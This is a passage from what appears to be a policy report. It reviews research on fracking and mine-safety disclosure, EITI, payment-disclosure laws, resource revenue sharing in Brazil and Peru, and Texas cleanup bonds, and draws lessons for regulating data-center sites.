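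Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2023), in *Internalizing Externalities*, asked whether nearby streams and rivers became cleaner as a result. In the version revised up to 2025, their data cover 154,324 wells in 16 states and 325,351 water readings taken between 2006 and 2019. The readings come from 2,209 watersheds, areas averaging 230 square miles in which all surface water drains to one point. They studied bromide, chloride, barium and strontium, four substances that are concentrated in fracking wastewater and do not break down in the environment. For simplicity, they call all four salts.

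These readings came mostly from federal databases, and the rest from state and regional monitoring, not from operators. They began years before the disclosure rules. Earlier research on the Toxic Release Inventory, a program under which American factories report their toxic emissions, relied on figures from the program itself, so nobody could compare them with the years before it started. Economists still argue about whether the program reduced pollution.

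Bonetti and colleagues used difference-in-differences. Suppose the chloride level in a watershed with fracking falls from 50 to 42 after a state's rule takes effect, while in a similar nearby watershed without fracking it falls from 50 to 48. The rule's estimated effect is 6 of the 8 points, because the other 2 would probably have happened anyway. The researchers compared each monitoring station with its own past and adjusted for rain and temperature. Because the states acted at different times, a single national event, such as a drop in the oil price, could not easily cause a fall after each state's rule took effect.

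Salt concentrations fell by 14% relative to other watersheds in the same state and by 9% relative to closer ones in the same river sub-basin. Both figures may be underestimates, because some of the comparison watersheds lay downstream of fracking and would have become cleaner too. When the researchers kept only comparison areas on higher ground, the estimate rose to about 17%. Of the four salts, only bromide showed no clear change, but monitoring stations measured it least often.

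It is unclear how much this helped people nearby, since Bonetti and colleagues did not measure anyone's health. The estimated drop in chloride was about 8 milligrams per liter. In an earlier study, they had found that fracking raised salt levels in surface water but left them well below the limits for toxicity. They point out, however, that small increases in these salts can damage life in streams, and that some communities get their drinking water from those streams.

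A second test tracked salt levels in water near individual wells. These levels tend to jump between 91 and 180 days after drilling starts, roughly when large amounts of wastewater reach the surface. After the disclosure rules, the jump was 22% smaller. Because the improvement appeared at a specific stage of the work, it is harder to attribute to cleaner farming or less road salt. Spill records from four states are also consistent with cleaner drilling, with leaks and other incidents becoming 5 to 6% less frequent.

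Bonetti and colleagues calculate that more than 90% of the reduction in salt came from changes in how operators ran their wells, rather than from less drilling, and that output per well stayed the same. The rate of new wells fell by almost 7%, according to IESE's *How disclosure mandates can make fracking greener* (2024), a summary from the business school where one of the researchers works. A host could therefore have kept most of its drilling and had cleaner streams.

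Bonetti and colleagues cite International Energy Agency estimates that stronger wells and proper wastewater treatment would add about $2.4 million to a well that costs between $4 million and $12 million. Not every operator probably adopted all of these measures, but the fall in spills suggests that operators found some precautions worth paying for once the public could identify their wells.

### Could something else have cleaned the streams?

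The improvement in water quality does not appear to be simply a recovery from bad spills that happened just before states adopted the rules. Bonetti and colleagues found no difference in trend between watersheds with and without fracking before the rules took effect. Pollution began to fall in the first year afterwards, and the reduction grew in the second year and then held steady. Accounting for earlier changes in water quality did not alter the result, and neither public pressure nor drilling intensity predicted which states would act first.

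A state might also have tightened other fracking rules at about the same time. When the researchers accounted for changes in each state's wastewater and well construction rules, the estimated effect stayed almost the same.

They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there should be none. Dissolved oxygen, fecal bacteria and phosphorus reflect farming, sewage and growth in general but are poor signs of fracking, and they showed no consistent change after the rules. Only one of the many estimates for them was statistically significant, which could easily be chance. Salt levels also did not clearly fall in areas with only conventional wells, to which the disclosure rules did not apply. A general cleanup of the oil industry or of rural streams should have shown up in at least one of these tests.

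A more technical worry is that when states adopt a rule at different dates, an ordinary difference-in-differences analysis can compare later adopters with early ones, which the rule has already changed. The researchers repeated the analysis state by state, using only watersheds not yet covered by any rule as the comparison group, and the estimates were slightly larger, if anything.

Streams improved about as much where chemical recipes had become less toxic as where they had not, so the improvement probably didn't come from drillers copying better recipes from rivals' forms. The salt comes mainly from deep rock, and a new recipe would do little to reduce it. The forms required operators to list the chemicals they pumped down, but the benefit to streams came largely from better handling of what came back up, which the forms did not describe. Being identifiable may have mattered more to operators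 than the particular facts on the form.

Bonetti and colleagues trace the improvement to public pressure. After the rules took effect, local newspapers published more about fracking's environmental effects, groups opposed to fracking reported more volunteers, and protests became more common. None of these had been rising faster before the rules. Salt levels fell further in areas that already had a local newspaper or environmental group, and further still where coverage or volunteering then increased. They also fell more where a larger share of wells belonged to publicly traded companies, which have to consider their shareholders and public reputation.

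These comparisons are less secure than the main finding because newspapers were not randomly assigned to counties. A county with a newspaper may also have richer residents, better-funded inspectors or more lawyers. Public pressure did grow more in counties with wealthier and better-educated households. If disclosure works through public pressure, the rules may have protected poorer counties least.

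How the data were published also mattered. Salt levels dropped further with each of three upgrades that made the FracFocus website easier to use. After years of complaints about the site, SkyTruth, an environmental group that analyzed the forms, welcomed FracFocus's 2015 decision to release the data in machine-readable form. States that set shorter filing deadlines also saw larger improvements. Stricter limits on trade-secret exemptions, which let operators withhold the names of some chemicals, made no clear difference. A legislator with limited political influence might do better to push for a promptly published, searchable record of every data center site than for tighter limits on trade secrets.

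### Safety records in company reports

American mines offer an unusual test because the information was already public. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal regulator, posts each mine's violations and injuries on its website. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, required companies that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to repeat much of this record in their reports to investors. The requirement took effect that August, according to the National Law Review. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) set detailed rules for it. Companies must also file a separate notice when they receive an imminent danger order, which an inspector issues for an especially serious hazard. They must report mine by mine, using the regulator's identification numbers, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

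*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners had to make these reports with mines whose owners did not. Anyone could look up either group's record on the regulator's website, so a difference that appeared after the law would show the effect of putting the facts in front of investors. The study covered 151 owners that report to the SEC, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*.

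Safety citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11% at their mines relative to the others, and injuries fell by 13%. These improvements came with a 0.9% drop in labor productivity, according to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* An earlier version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, estimated that citations and injuries each fell by about 10%, so the estimates changed slightly with revision but did not depend on a single method of analysis.

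Investors reacted to the repeated information. When a company reported an imminent danger order in a notice to the SEC as well as on the regulator's website, mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared on the website alone. The typical share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse. Funds that advertise socially responsible investing responded most strongly. Investors may not have known about the regulator's site, or may have found its records hard to follow, but they routinely read SEC filings.

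The timing is a reason for caution, because an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia had killed 29 miners earlier in 2010. The regulator responded with surprise inspections at 111 mines from April to August, issuing 2,660 citations, according to Safety+Health's *MSHA crackdown yields thousands of citations*. Disasters can change behavior without pressure from investors. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Coal Mining* (Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues, 2015) found that after a disaster, fatalities at mines in the same state fell by 68% and less severe accidents by 23%.

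Christensen and colleagues' comparison cancels out any reaction that affected all mines equally, but a reaction that was stronger among companies with shareholders would be wrongly counted as an effect of the new reports. The share-price evidence makes the investor explanation more believable because it concerns the notices themselves, but it cannot show how much of the fall in injuries the notices caused.

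The citation counts are also more reliable than the injury counts, because inspectors write the citations while mine operators report the injuries. A company that wants to avoid embarrassing its shareholders could simply report fewer injuries. The fall in citations is harder to explain by underreporting, but citations record hazards, many of which never hurt anyone.

Woody, a law scholar, objects that the requirement covers only companies registered with the SEC, leaving miners at other companies with no added protection. She also thinks social goals stretch the purpose of securities law too far. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (2022), Christensen himself called a broad requirement to report on environmental, social and governance matters premature. He argued that many of its supporters had first asked for direct regulation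 and turned to disclosure because it met "the least political resistance". His study concerned a narrow set of safety records that a federal inspector had already checked, and he saw too little evidence for a much wider duty to disclose.

The study is encouraging for communities near a mine, but the evidence is indirect because the people who avoided injury were miners. Many miners live nearby, but the researchers did not measure dust, water or anything else that reaches neighbors who work elsewhere.

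### What a disclosure rule for data centers would need

Both American rules linked the disclosed information to a named site and its operator. A resident could look up a nearby well on FracFocus, and an investor could see which mine had received an order. EITI reports also identify companies, but they mainly cover payments to governments, which reveal little about how safely or cleanly a company runs a site. The Mozambican campaign was loosely similar to the American rules. It gave the location of the gas and named the companies, but people used the information mainly to deal with their own leaders and neighbors.

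For a data center, the equivalent would be figures for each building or campus, published under the operator's name. A statewide total for water use would let every operator blame the others. A lone data center should be easier to hold responsible than a fracking well. Bonetti and colleagues found an improvement even though salt in a stream could have come from any of several operators in the watershed.

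Someone other than the company also has to measure the harm. Public agencies took the water readings in the fracking study, and federal inspectors wrote the mine citations. Such records let researchers judge whether a rule works and help outsiders catch a company that breaks it. Environmental groups, for instance, can test streams for the salts that fracking leaves behind. A county could ask its water utility for a data center's meter readings and place its own noise and air monitors at the property line. It should start monitoring before construction, because a noise reading from a finished site can't show how quiet the site was before.

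Then someone has to penalize the company for the harm. Shareholders did so in mining, and newspapers and local groups seem to have done so in fracking. Drillers had a particular reason to care about local opinion because they kept needing new wells. A cloud company that plans to expand on the same site has a similar reason. But a company that has built all it wants, in a county with no newspaper or organized opposition, could publish a bad noise reading every month and lose nothing. Such a county would need to fine the company for bad readings.

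For disclosure to help, the company also needs a way to reduce the harm without giving up the project. Drillers could prevent spills and keep producing, and mines became safer with a small loss of productivity. Data-center operators can similarly reduce noise and exhaust with quieter fans or cleaner generators. But they can't lower residents' power bills just by being more careful, because regulators decide how to divide the cost of new power plants and lines. Publishing a data center's electricity use might still help residents argue their case before the regulator.

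None of this evidence covers the stage when secrecy around data centers is greatest. Fracking operators usually filed their forms after drilling had begun, and the mines in Christensen and colleagues' study were already in business, so both rules improved conduct at existing sites. The Mozambican campaign came before any gas production, but the location of the gas was fixed and residents had no vote on the project. These studies did not test whether earlier disclosure would help a county refuse a bad data center or win better terms for one it accepts.

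## Country comparisons of publishing payments and contracts

Mining and oil countries have also tried national disclosure, mostly of financial information. The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) began in 2003 on the idea that citizens who know what companies pay can ask their government where the money went. Chile became its 55th member in September 2025, according to EITI's *2025 Progress Report*. Researchers can therefore compare many members with countries that never joined. Most have studied national budgets and reputations, and few have studied conditions near mines.

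### How EITI works

In *Governance in extractive industries and resource revenue mobilization in developing countries*, Pafadnam describes how a country joins the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI). The government announces that it will join, names an official to lead the work and forms a national board (EITI's "multi-stakeholder group") of government, company and civil society representatives. The board writes a work plan and oversees regular reports on the country's oil, gas and mining revenue.

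For each EITI report, an independent reviewer asks companies what they paid, asks the government what it received, and reconciles the two. If a mine reports $40 million in royalties and the treasury reports $37 million, someone has to explain the $3 million difference. Comparing records between countries can reveal larger gaps. Cameroon reported exporting 22 kilograms of gold in 2023, while the United Arab Emirates recorded importing more than 15 tonnes from Cameroon. After Cameroon's EITI report highlighted this gap, the mines ministry tightened its oversight of small-scale gold mining. In Liberia, the national board referred suspicious payments to the anti-corruption commission, and the referral led to plans to audit all mining payments from 2018 to 2025.

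Since 2021 the EITI standard has also required members to publish new contracts and licences, which contain promises that don't appear in payment figures. In December 2025 Guinea published the revised agreements for Simandou, one of the world's largest iron-ore projects, including the companies' environmental and social obligations. Published contracts also let outsiders look for problems in a deal before they occur. Trinidad and Tobago's EITI body analyzed six oil and gas contracts and found that, when prices are low, the state's share of the profits may not cover the taxes and royalties it is meant to cover.

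EITI's international board then scores each country on how well it meets the standard, a step called validation. In 2025 the United Kingdom scored 87.5 points and Tajikistan 55. The board can also suspend or remove a country, and it removed Honduras that year. The score measures disclosure and consultation, so a country could score well even as water quality near its mines declines.

National secrecy laws can block even the financial reporting. Angola's laws restrict publication of tax and payment data. In Mozambique, TotalEnergies has claimed more than $4.5 billion in extra costs from the five-year suspension of its gas project, in the region where Armand and colleagues ran their information campaign. If the government accepts the costs as refundable, less profit will be left to share. EITI requires Mozambique to publish the estimates behind its revenue forecasts, but *Transparency in Transition*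 (2026), by the Mozambican watchdog Centre for Public Integrity, describes a conflict between that requirement and the country's tax-confidentiality rules.

### What changed in member countries

By 2017 researchers had evaluated EITI 50 times. *Has the EITI been successful?*, a review from U4, an anti-corruption research center at CMI in Norway, concluded that EITI had succeeded in spreading transparency as a norm and had done fairly well at getting members to report on time. It found little systematic evidence that the reports had stirred public debate, and no established link to development outcomes such as lower poverty. The evidence that members attracted more foreign investment was relatively strong, but nobody had tested whether governments received a larger share of the revenue. The University of Sussex's *Transparency is not a panacea for the resource curse, new study finds* summarizes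 a study of the first 16 countries to comply fully with the standard. On most measures of governance and development between 1996 and 2014, they did no better than before they complied or than other countries.

Evidence on local harm was even scarcer. Rathinam, Finetti and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of transparency and accountability interventions in the extractive sectors*, searched for studies in low- and middle-income countries that had a credible comparison group. They found 20, including nine evaluations of EITI. Only two of the 20 measured environmental outcomes, and neither concerned EITI. The few studies of conflict mostly used national indices of political stability, which would barely change in response to a violent land dispute at a single mine.

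Later research has mainly added evidence on economic outcomes. Pafadnam (2024) studied economic growth. Pafadnam's *Does implementing the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) increase resource revenue in developing countries?* (2026) examined the revenue that 83 governments collected from extraction, extending the earlier work on 67 countries. Kinda's *Driving fiscal growth* (2025) examined tax revenue, and Kinda and Thiombiano's *Does transparency matter?* (2023) examined deforestation. A program funded by Germany's development ministry, BMZ, commissioned *Identifying Key Enabling Factors for Successfully Leveraging the EITI Process* (BMZ, 2026), which covers foreign investment and corruption.

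| Outcome | Source | Countries and years | Comparison | Estimated effect of membership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government revenue from extraction | Pafadnam, earlier version | 67, 1995–2020 | Members and non-members, difference-in-differences | Up 1.84 percentage points of GDP |
| Growth in GDP per person | Pafadnam | 99, 1995–2019 | Members and non-members, difference-in-differences | Up 0.69 percentage points |
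| Tax revenue | Kinda | 83, 2001–2017 | Matched members and non-members, difference-in-differences | Up |
| Loss of forest | Kinda and Thiombiano | 83, 2001–2017 | Members and reweighted non-members | Down 300–760 hectares |
| Foreign investment | BMZ | 55 members, 2000–2023 | Each member with itself | Clear rise in 6, clear fall in 2 |
| Perceived corruption | BMZ | 57 members, 2000–2023 | Each member with itself | Clear improvement in 17, clear worsening in 2 |

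The revenue effect is large. In a country with a GDP of $50 billion, an increase of 1.84 percentage points of GDP would add $920 million a year. Pafadnam found a less lasting effect on growth, which appeared one and two years after a country joined and again after five and six years, but not in the long term.

Higher revenue can also come with more local harm. Pafadnam attributes the increase mainly to a better investment climate, more foreign investment and larger exports of oil, gas and minerals. If members collect more because companies dig and drill more, people near the sites may face more dust and dirtier water. Whether they gain overall would depend on how the government spends the money and how strictly it regulates the new sites, and the revenue figures don't measure either.

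The deforestation result comes closest to measuring local harm. Kinda and Thiombiano argue that a fair and open tax system can pay for other ways of making a living, so that people clear less forest. But 760 hectares is 7.6 square kilometers, a small area for most countries, and we can't tell from a national total whether the trees stood near a mine.

### Countries that choose to join

Governments choose whether to join EITI, and their reasons may also affect the outcomes. *The Transparency Paradox*, a study of why corrupt governments sign up, argues that they want a better reputation with donors and expect more aid. Its statistics show that aid increases as countries move through the EITI process. They also show a fall in corruption, which the researchers attribute to the national boards. But a government trying to please donors may also rewrite its mining law and replace its tax chief in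 the year it joins EITI, and the comparison would then count the results of all three as EITI's.

Pafadnam's revenue estimates deal with this problem best. Difference-in-differences cancels out fixed differences between countries, and his version also allows for countries that temporarily lost their membership. The increase in revenue held when he accounted for world resource prices and ran placebo tests. A wider reform that began when a country joined could still explain part of it. Kinda and Thiombiano gave more weight to non-members that resembled members on measured traits, but this doesn't account for unmeasured ones, such as a president's determination to clean up the mines ministry.

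BMZ's regressions are much weaker evidence. They compare each member's years inside EITI with its years outside, using about 15 yearly observations per country and no non-members. Most countries joined partway through the period and stayed, so any long-term improvement could show up as an effect of EITI. In Guyana, foreign investment was about five times as high in member years, after adjustment for credit ratings and other business indicators, but oil is a far more likely reason than the reports. ExxonMobil found oil off Guyana in 2015, two years before the country joined, and production began in 2019.

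Some of the significant results may also be due to chance. With 55 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about three would look significant even if EITI had no effect. BMZ found eight, and two of those were falls. BMZ also found no strong relationship between how well countries applied the standard and how much they gained, though there should be one if EITI were attracting the investors. Guatemala shows a clear rise even though EITI has suspended it.

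The corruption results are more consistent, but they rely on perception indices, which record the opinions of experts and business people. Joining a well-known transparency scheme might improve those opinions even if officials take as many bribes as before. The indices also cover a whole country, so they combine perceived corruption in mining licensing with that among traffic police and customs officers. CMI's reviewers had already advised researchers to measure corruption in the resource sector itself.

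BMZ acknowledges that its figures show only correlation, and adds interviews to explain them. The country cases rest on four interviews in Zambia and two in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. BMZ's summary says that the Congolese reforms have not yet produced statistically significant gains in foreign investment, but the country has one of the clearest increases in the regressions. One of the other interviewees complained that local governments struggle to use EITI data: "Information just does not trickle down."

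### Laws that make companies report

Other disclosure laws apply to companies wherever they operate, whether or not the host country has joined a disclosure scheme. Serafeim and Healy (2015), in *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure*, found that oil and gas companies rarely published their payments by choice, and that their share prices fell when regulators announced mandates. Between 2014 and 2017, European countries and Canada introduced rules for extractive companies that are listed or large. Each company must publish a yearly report that breaks down its payments by project, payment type and the government body paid.

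Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures on Corporate Payment and Investment Policies Abroad*, compared companies under these disclosure rules with competitors from elsewhere that extracted the same resource in the same country. He took the payment data from EITI reports by 13 host countries, which covered both groups before and after the rules. Companies that had to disclose paid host governments about 12% more, and their new investment fell by 28% relative to their competitors'. The two groups had followed similar trends before the rules.

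Host countries lost less than 28% of investment overall, because competitors that did not have to disclose invested more and took over some of the business. In African oil and gas auctions, disclosing companies bid less often and won fewer licences. When a licence passed to a company not covered by the rules, output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points relative to licences that passed to disclosing companies. Rauter attributes this shift to the rules' uneven coverage rather than to disclosure itself.

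Companies seem to have paid governments more to protect their own reputations. The effects were stronger for companies that campaigners had already targeted or that received heavy press coverage, just as rivers in the fracking study improved more where local newspapers and environmental groups were active. Rauter did not measure pollution or violence. If projects moved to companies that care less about bad publicity, people living nearby could be worse off even where the government collected more money.

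How much detail companies must disclose about their payments is disputed in the United States, which left EITI in 2017. Dodd-Frank required a rule on payments to governments, which the SEC issued for the third time in March 2021, according to Nissen (2021) in *Stag Hunt*. Lee (2020), then an SEC commissioner, objected that the rule lets companies combine payments so broadly that investors and anti-corruption groups can't see what they need to know.

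### What a data-center version would publish

A list of payments would leave out much of the money in a typical data-center deal, because the host's largest contribution is often tax it doesn't collect. Suppose an operator buys $1 billion of servers in a state that exempts them from a 6% sales tax, and pays the county $8 million in property tax and $1 million under a CBA. An EITI-style report would show $9 million going to the public. If the company would have come without the exemption, the state also lost $60 million in sales tax, leaving the public with a net loss of $51 million that year. If the company came only because of the exemption, the state lost no sales tax it could have collected. A report can't establish which is true, but it can give residents the figures they need to debate it.

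The report should show each government's gains and costs separately. In this example the county gains $9 million and the state bears the whole cost, so the two could reasonably disagree about the data center. The European and Canadian rules separate payments by government, and a data-center law could do the same for tax relief. The report should also name the company that receives the relief. Arezki and Rota-Graziosi (2026), in *Power fragmentation and the resource curse*, found that countries forgo more revenue through tax relief when the mines minister shares a birthplace or ethnicity with the head of government. This suggests that politicians sometimes grant relief for reasons unrelated to its public value.

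Tax relief is harder to reconcile than a royalty because there is no payment to check. The operator knows what it bought, but the tax agency may know only that the operator qualifies for the exemption. Operators would have to report their exempt purchases for each site, and an auditor could check a sample against invoices. Abated property tax is easier to reconcile because the assessor already has the property's value and the tax rate. The law would also need to override taxpayer confidentiality for these figures, or a state could face the same obstacle as Angola and Mozambique.

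A voluntary scheme would probably attract few members, because an American county that hosts a data center can't expect the aid and donor approval that gave governments a reason to join EITI. A mandate should cover every operator in the state, including private developers that build for cloud companies. If it applied only to listed companies, Rauter's results suggest that some projects would move to developers that don't have to publish. A state acting alone might still lose projects to neighboring states, but a national law would avoid that problem.

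Residents need more than financial information. In 2025 the Philippines ordered its finance department to set up yearly publication of financial, tax and environmental information for each mining company. A data-center law could likewise require publication of each site's tax relief alongside its water use, noise readings and generator hours. Officials could then set conditions for renewing the relief and check whether the operator had met them.

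Publishing the abatements and CBAs themselves would let a county see what the same company had accepted elsewhere, which would make bluffs like BMW's harder to sustain. But companies would read the contracts too, and could open negotiations in the next county by demanding the most generous tax break published. Counties could counter that demand more easily if the published agreements also included the noise limits and water caps that other hosts had won.

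## Natural experiments on revenue sharing, local purchasing and cleanup bonds

Residents can learn from published accounts how much a company paid, but whether the money helped them depends on how it reached them. "Benefit sharing" covers very different arrangements. A government can pass some of a company's taxes on to local councils or residents. A company can hire and buy locally, or it can lodge a cleanup bond, which it gets back only if it cleans up the site. Taxes and wages can compensate people for living near a site but give the company no reason to run it more cleanly, whereas a bond can prevent harm. Natural experiments in Brazil, Peru and Texas show how well each arrangement worked.

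### Extra money for Brazilian towns

Brazil's oil company, Petrobras, pays royalties that reach the municipalities near its oil fields. *Do oil windfalls improve living standards?* (Caselli and Michaels, 2013) compares municipalities with different amounts of oil. In an earlier version, Caselli and Michaels (2009) found that offshore oil had no effect on the rest of the local economy. Towns near offshore fields therefore received royalties but hardly any of the jobs and contracts that usually come with drilling. Similarly, a county with a data center may receive a large tax payment from a building that employs few people. Any change in living standards in the oil towns would come mostly from how they spent the royalties.

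The oil towns received more revenue and reported spending more on a range of public services. But household surveys and administrative records showed much smaller gains, if any, in infrastructure, services, social payments and household income. The 2009 version used news reports and federal police data to look for the missing money, and found that very large oil output led to more alleged illegal activity involving mayors. These were only allegations, and reporters may watch rich towns more closely.

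Stronger evidence on corruption comes from extra money unrelated to oil. Brazil's federal government sends every municipality a transfer that jumps at population thresholds, so a town just above a threshold gets more than a similar town just below it. *The Political Resource Curse* (Brollo, Nannicini and colleagues, 2012) compared such towns using the results of random federal audits. A 10% larger transfer made auditors 4.7 percentage points more likely to find corruption, broadly defined, and 7.3 points more likely to find severe violations.

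Brollo and colleagues explain this with a model in which voters can see public services but not theft. If a mayor steals 5 from a budget of 100, services are 5% worse, and voters may decide that the mayor is incompetent. If the budget is 200, stealing 5 makes services only 2.5% worse, which is easier to miss. Voters seemed to punish corruption less where transfers were larger. Mayors who received 10% more in transfers were 4 percentage points more likely to win re-election, and fewer of their opponents had college degrees. Armand and colleagues cite another study in which oil revenue also helped incumbents.

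Some of the money may still do good. Brollo and colleagues cite research showing that the same kind of transfer raised school spending and literacy in the 1980s, and evidence that mayors whom the audits exposed as corrupt were more likely to lose the next election. A town that expects a windfall could therefore protect some of it by having an outsider audit the budget and publish the results before people vote.

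### Mining transfers in Peru

Peru returns half of the profit tax on mining to local and regional governments through a transfer called the *canon*. If a mine pays $100 million in profit tax, the mining district gets $5 million, municipalities in the same province share $12.5 million, municipalities in the wider region share $20 million, and the regional government gets the remaining $12.5 million. Poorer municipalities receive larger shares of the provincial and regional money. The governments must invest the money in public projects, and the finance ministry monitors their spending.

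Murillo and Sardon (2024), in *Commodity Booms, Local State Capacity, and Development*, compared districts that received large transfers during the boom of 2004 to 2011, when copper and gold prices quadrupled, with districts that received little or nothing. They also checked whether the difference was larger where the municipality had collected more tax per person before the boom, which they took as a sign of competence. Companies might have chosen to mine in places with better prospects, so they also predicted each district's transfer from the copper and gold in its soil, which settlers could not have known about.

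Household income rose only in districts with competent municipalities. Roads and sewer connections also improved more there, although weaker municipalities had received similar sums. Social unrest increased only where a weak municipality received a large transfer, so revenue sharing seems to have created an additional harm for people in those districts. Competence was not randomly assigned, so something else about the better-run districts could explain their success. But among municipalities that received little mining money, competent and weak ones changed in similar ways during the boom, which makes that less likely.

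Bancalari and Rud (2026), in *Resource Windfalls, Public Expenditure and Local Economies*, are more optimistic. They studied about 1,600 municipalities that had no mines or wells of their own but received a share of the revenue because a neighboring district had them. Between 2006 and 2018, each extra dollar of municipal spending raised local output by about $1.30, and by $1.60 in rural areas. Rural incomes rose and poverty fell. The size of the effect is uncertain, since their 2025 version of the paper put the gain at $2.79 to $3.86 per dollar. There is stronger evidence that the spending raised output at all. In the 2025 version, the result held when they compared neighboring municipalities on opposite sides of a regional border, which can receive very different sums.

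These gains in poor rural areas are hard to reconcile with Murillo and Sardon's finding that only competent municipalities benefited. The findings may differ because Murillo and Sardon focused on the districts with the largest transfers, some of which received more than ten times what they collected in tax. A small office that can manage two new roads may not be able to manage twenty. Other results are also mixed. Arreaza and Reuter (2012), in *Can a Mining Windfall Improve Welfare?*, found no significant difference in public services between municipalities that received the canon and those that did not. *Poverty, Inequality, and the Local Natural Resource Curse* (2013) found higher consumption and less poverty in mining districts, but more inequality throughout their provinces.

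Bancalari and Rud's study is the best evidence that shared revenue can raise incomes, but it left out the districts with mines, so the gains it found went to people who did not live beside one. A municipality with a mine could spend its share of the revenue on a clinic, but it could not order the mine to control its dust, because only the national government can license, regulate or punish a mining company in Peru.

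### Sharing data-center revenue with the neighbors

An American county usually has more power than a Peruvian municipality, since it can set zoning conditions and noise limits, and it may have better auditors than a small Brazilian town. But it can still send most of the money to people who bear none of the harm. Suppose a data center pays $8 million a year in property tax, and a county of 20,000 households uses all of it to cut every household's taxes by the same amount. Each household gains $400. If 200 of them can hear the generators, those households together receive $80,000, or 1% of the money. Reserving a tenth of the revenue for them would give each one $4,000.

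Direct payments also avoid some of the trouble in Brazil, because it is harder for a mayor to skim money that residents expect to receive themselves. Alaska pays residents an oil dividend from an investment fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, so payments can continue after the oil runs out. A similar fund would suit a county whose tax revenue from servers falls steeply as the servers age. But Alaska pays the same dividend to people who live next to an oil field and people who live hundreds of miles away, so it shares wealth without compensating anyone for local harm.

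Most places that host data centers would also have much less revenue to share. Even the $600 million a year that Virginia can keep from its new electricity tax would come to less than $70 for each of its nearly nine million residents.

A fixed payment, however large, gives a data center's operator no financial incentive to reduce noise, because the operator owes the same amount whether it runs its generators for ten hours a year or a thousand. If it instead owed each nearby household $50 for every night above the noise limit, it could save money by reducing the noise. These payments would also help prevent harm, provided someone other than the operator measured the noise.

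### Buying and hiring near a gold mine

The best-known evidence on local purchasing comes from Yanacocha, a large gold mine in northern Peru. *Natural Resources and Local Communities* (Aragón and Rud, 2013) uses yearly household surveys from 1997 to 2006 to study the effects of changes in the mine's demand for local goods and services. Real incomes rose in the market that supplied the mine and in the surrounding area, but not farther away. Unskilled workers outside mining also gained, probably because suppliers needed more staff, who spent their wages nearby.

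Prices also rose for things that people can't easily bring in from elsewhere, which usually include housing and local services. The income gains in the study are adjusted for inflation, so local people were better off on average. A pensioner who paid higher rent and sold nothing to the mine or its workers could still have been worse off.

Orihuela and Gamarra-Echenique revisited the mine in *Fading local effects* (2019) and found that the gains faded as the gold ran out. The boom had helped unskilled services but not manufacturing or skilled services, so few businesses could carry on without the mine. Poverty within 100 kilometers of the mine fell during the boom and rose by about as much in the bust.

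The share of people who reported being sick also fell in the boom and rose in the bust, which suggests that income had some effect on health. But the data are self-reported, and figures for an area that wide could hide serious pollution in a few villages downstream. Local purchasing also gives a mine no reason to pollute less. It can raise average incomes while families who depend on a particular stream lose their water.

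A data center has much less to buy locally, because most of its capital cost is computing equipment from a few specialized manufacturers. Of every $1 billion invested, only about $200 million is left for land, buildings, power and cooling, and some of that goes to distant suppliers. If local firms won a quarter of the $200 million, they would receive $50 million, mostly during construction.

The workforce at one building also drops from a peak of about 1,500 to about 50 when construction ends, usually within 18 months. The boom could therefore end much sooner than it did at Yanacocha, unless the company keeps adding buildings. A hiring or purchasing clause would help most if it covered both construction and the lasting work that local firms can do, such as electrical maintenance and security. The county should also be wary of planning for the peak. Temporary workers may push up rents, which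 benefits landlords but hurts tenants who have no connection to the project.

### Why a small company can walk away

Pollution can last much longer than the wages. In 2007 the city of Midland, Texas, complained that a disposal well owned by Heritage Standard, a small company, had contaminated its groundwater with salt. The state regulator ordered the company to clean it up. Heritage Standard filed for bankruptcy in 2010 and left six inactive wells for the state to plug. According to The Texas Tribune, the cleanup was still unfinished more than two decades after the city discovered the pollution.

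Limited liability makes this possible. If a company causes more damage than it can pay for, its owners normally lose what they invested but don't have to pay the rest. Suppose a driller can spend $20,000 on a safety measure that removes a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 million in damage. The expected damage is $100,000, so the measure is worth buying. A company large enough to pay for the damage would buy it, but a company with only $50,000 in assets can lose no more than that. Its expected loss is $5,000, so it saves money by taking the risk. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, because a court judgment is of little use against a company that can't pay it.

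Cleanup costs pose a similar problem, but they are certain to arise. Operators have to plug a well when it stops producing, to keep gas and dirty water from escaping. If plugging costs $30,000 and the well no longer earns anything, a company with few other assets may prefer to close down rather than pay. The well then becomes an orphan, with no solvent owner responsible for it. If the company had deposited $30,000 in advance, it would gain nothing by leaving, because the state could use the deposit to plug the well.

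Companies often buy a guarantee from an insurer instead of depositing cash. The insurer has to pay if the company doesn't, so it has a reason to check the company's finances and safety record first. It can charge a risky company more or refuse to cover it. A bonding rule can therefore keep careless companies out of the business before they cause damage.

### What happened when Texas required bonds

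The Texas legislature passed a law in June 2001 requiring all oil and gas operators to provide a bond or similar guarantee. It took effect in March 2002, but each company had to comply only when it next renewed its yearly licence. The regulator had assigned the renewal months, so companies could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower (2019) used this rollout to study the rule's effects on companies and the environment in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*.

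Many of the smallest operators left. In the year the rule took effect, 28% of the smallest fifth of firms went out of business, up from about 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at about 7%. Small firms that remained produced about 5% less once they had a bond. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better environmental records, so Texas gave up little oil and gas. Boomhower's online appendix gives these estimates of the change in harm:

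| Outcome | All firms | Smallest 80% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, left by firms going out of business | −65% | −76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | −25% | −33% |
| Well blowouts per active drilling rig | −69% | No separate estimate |

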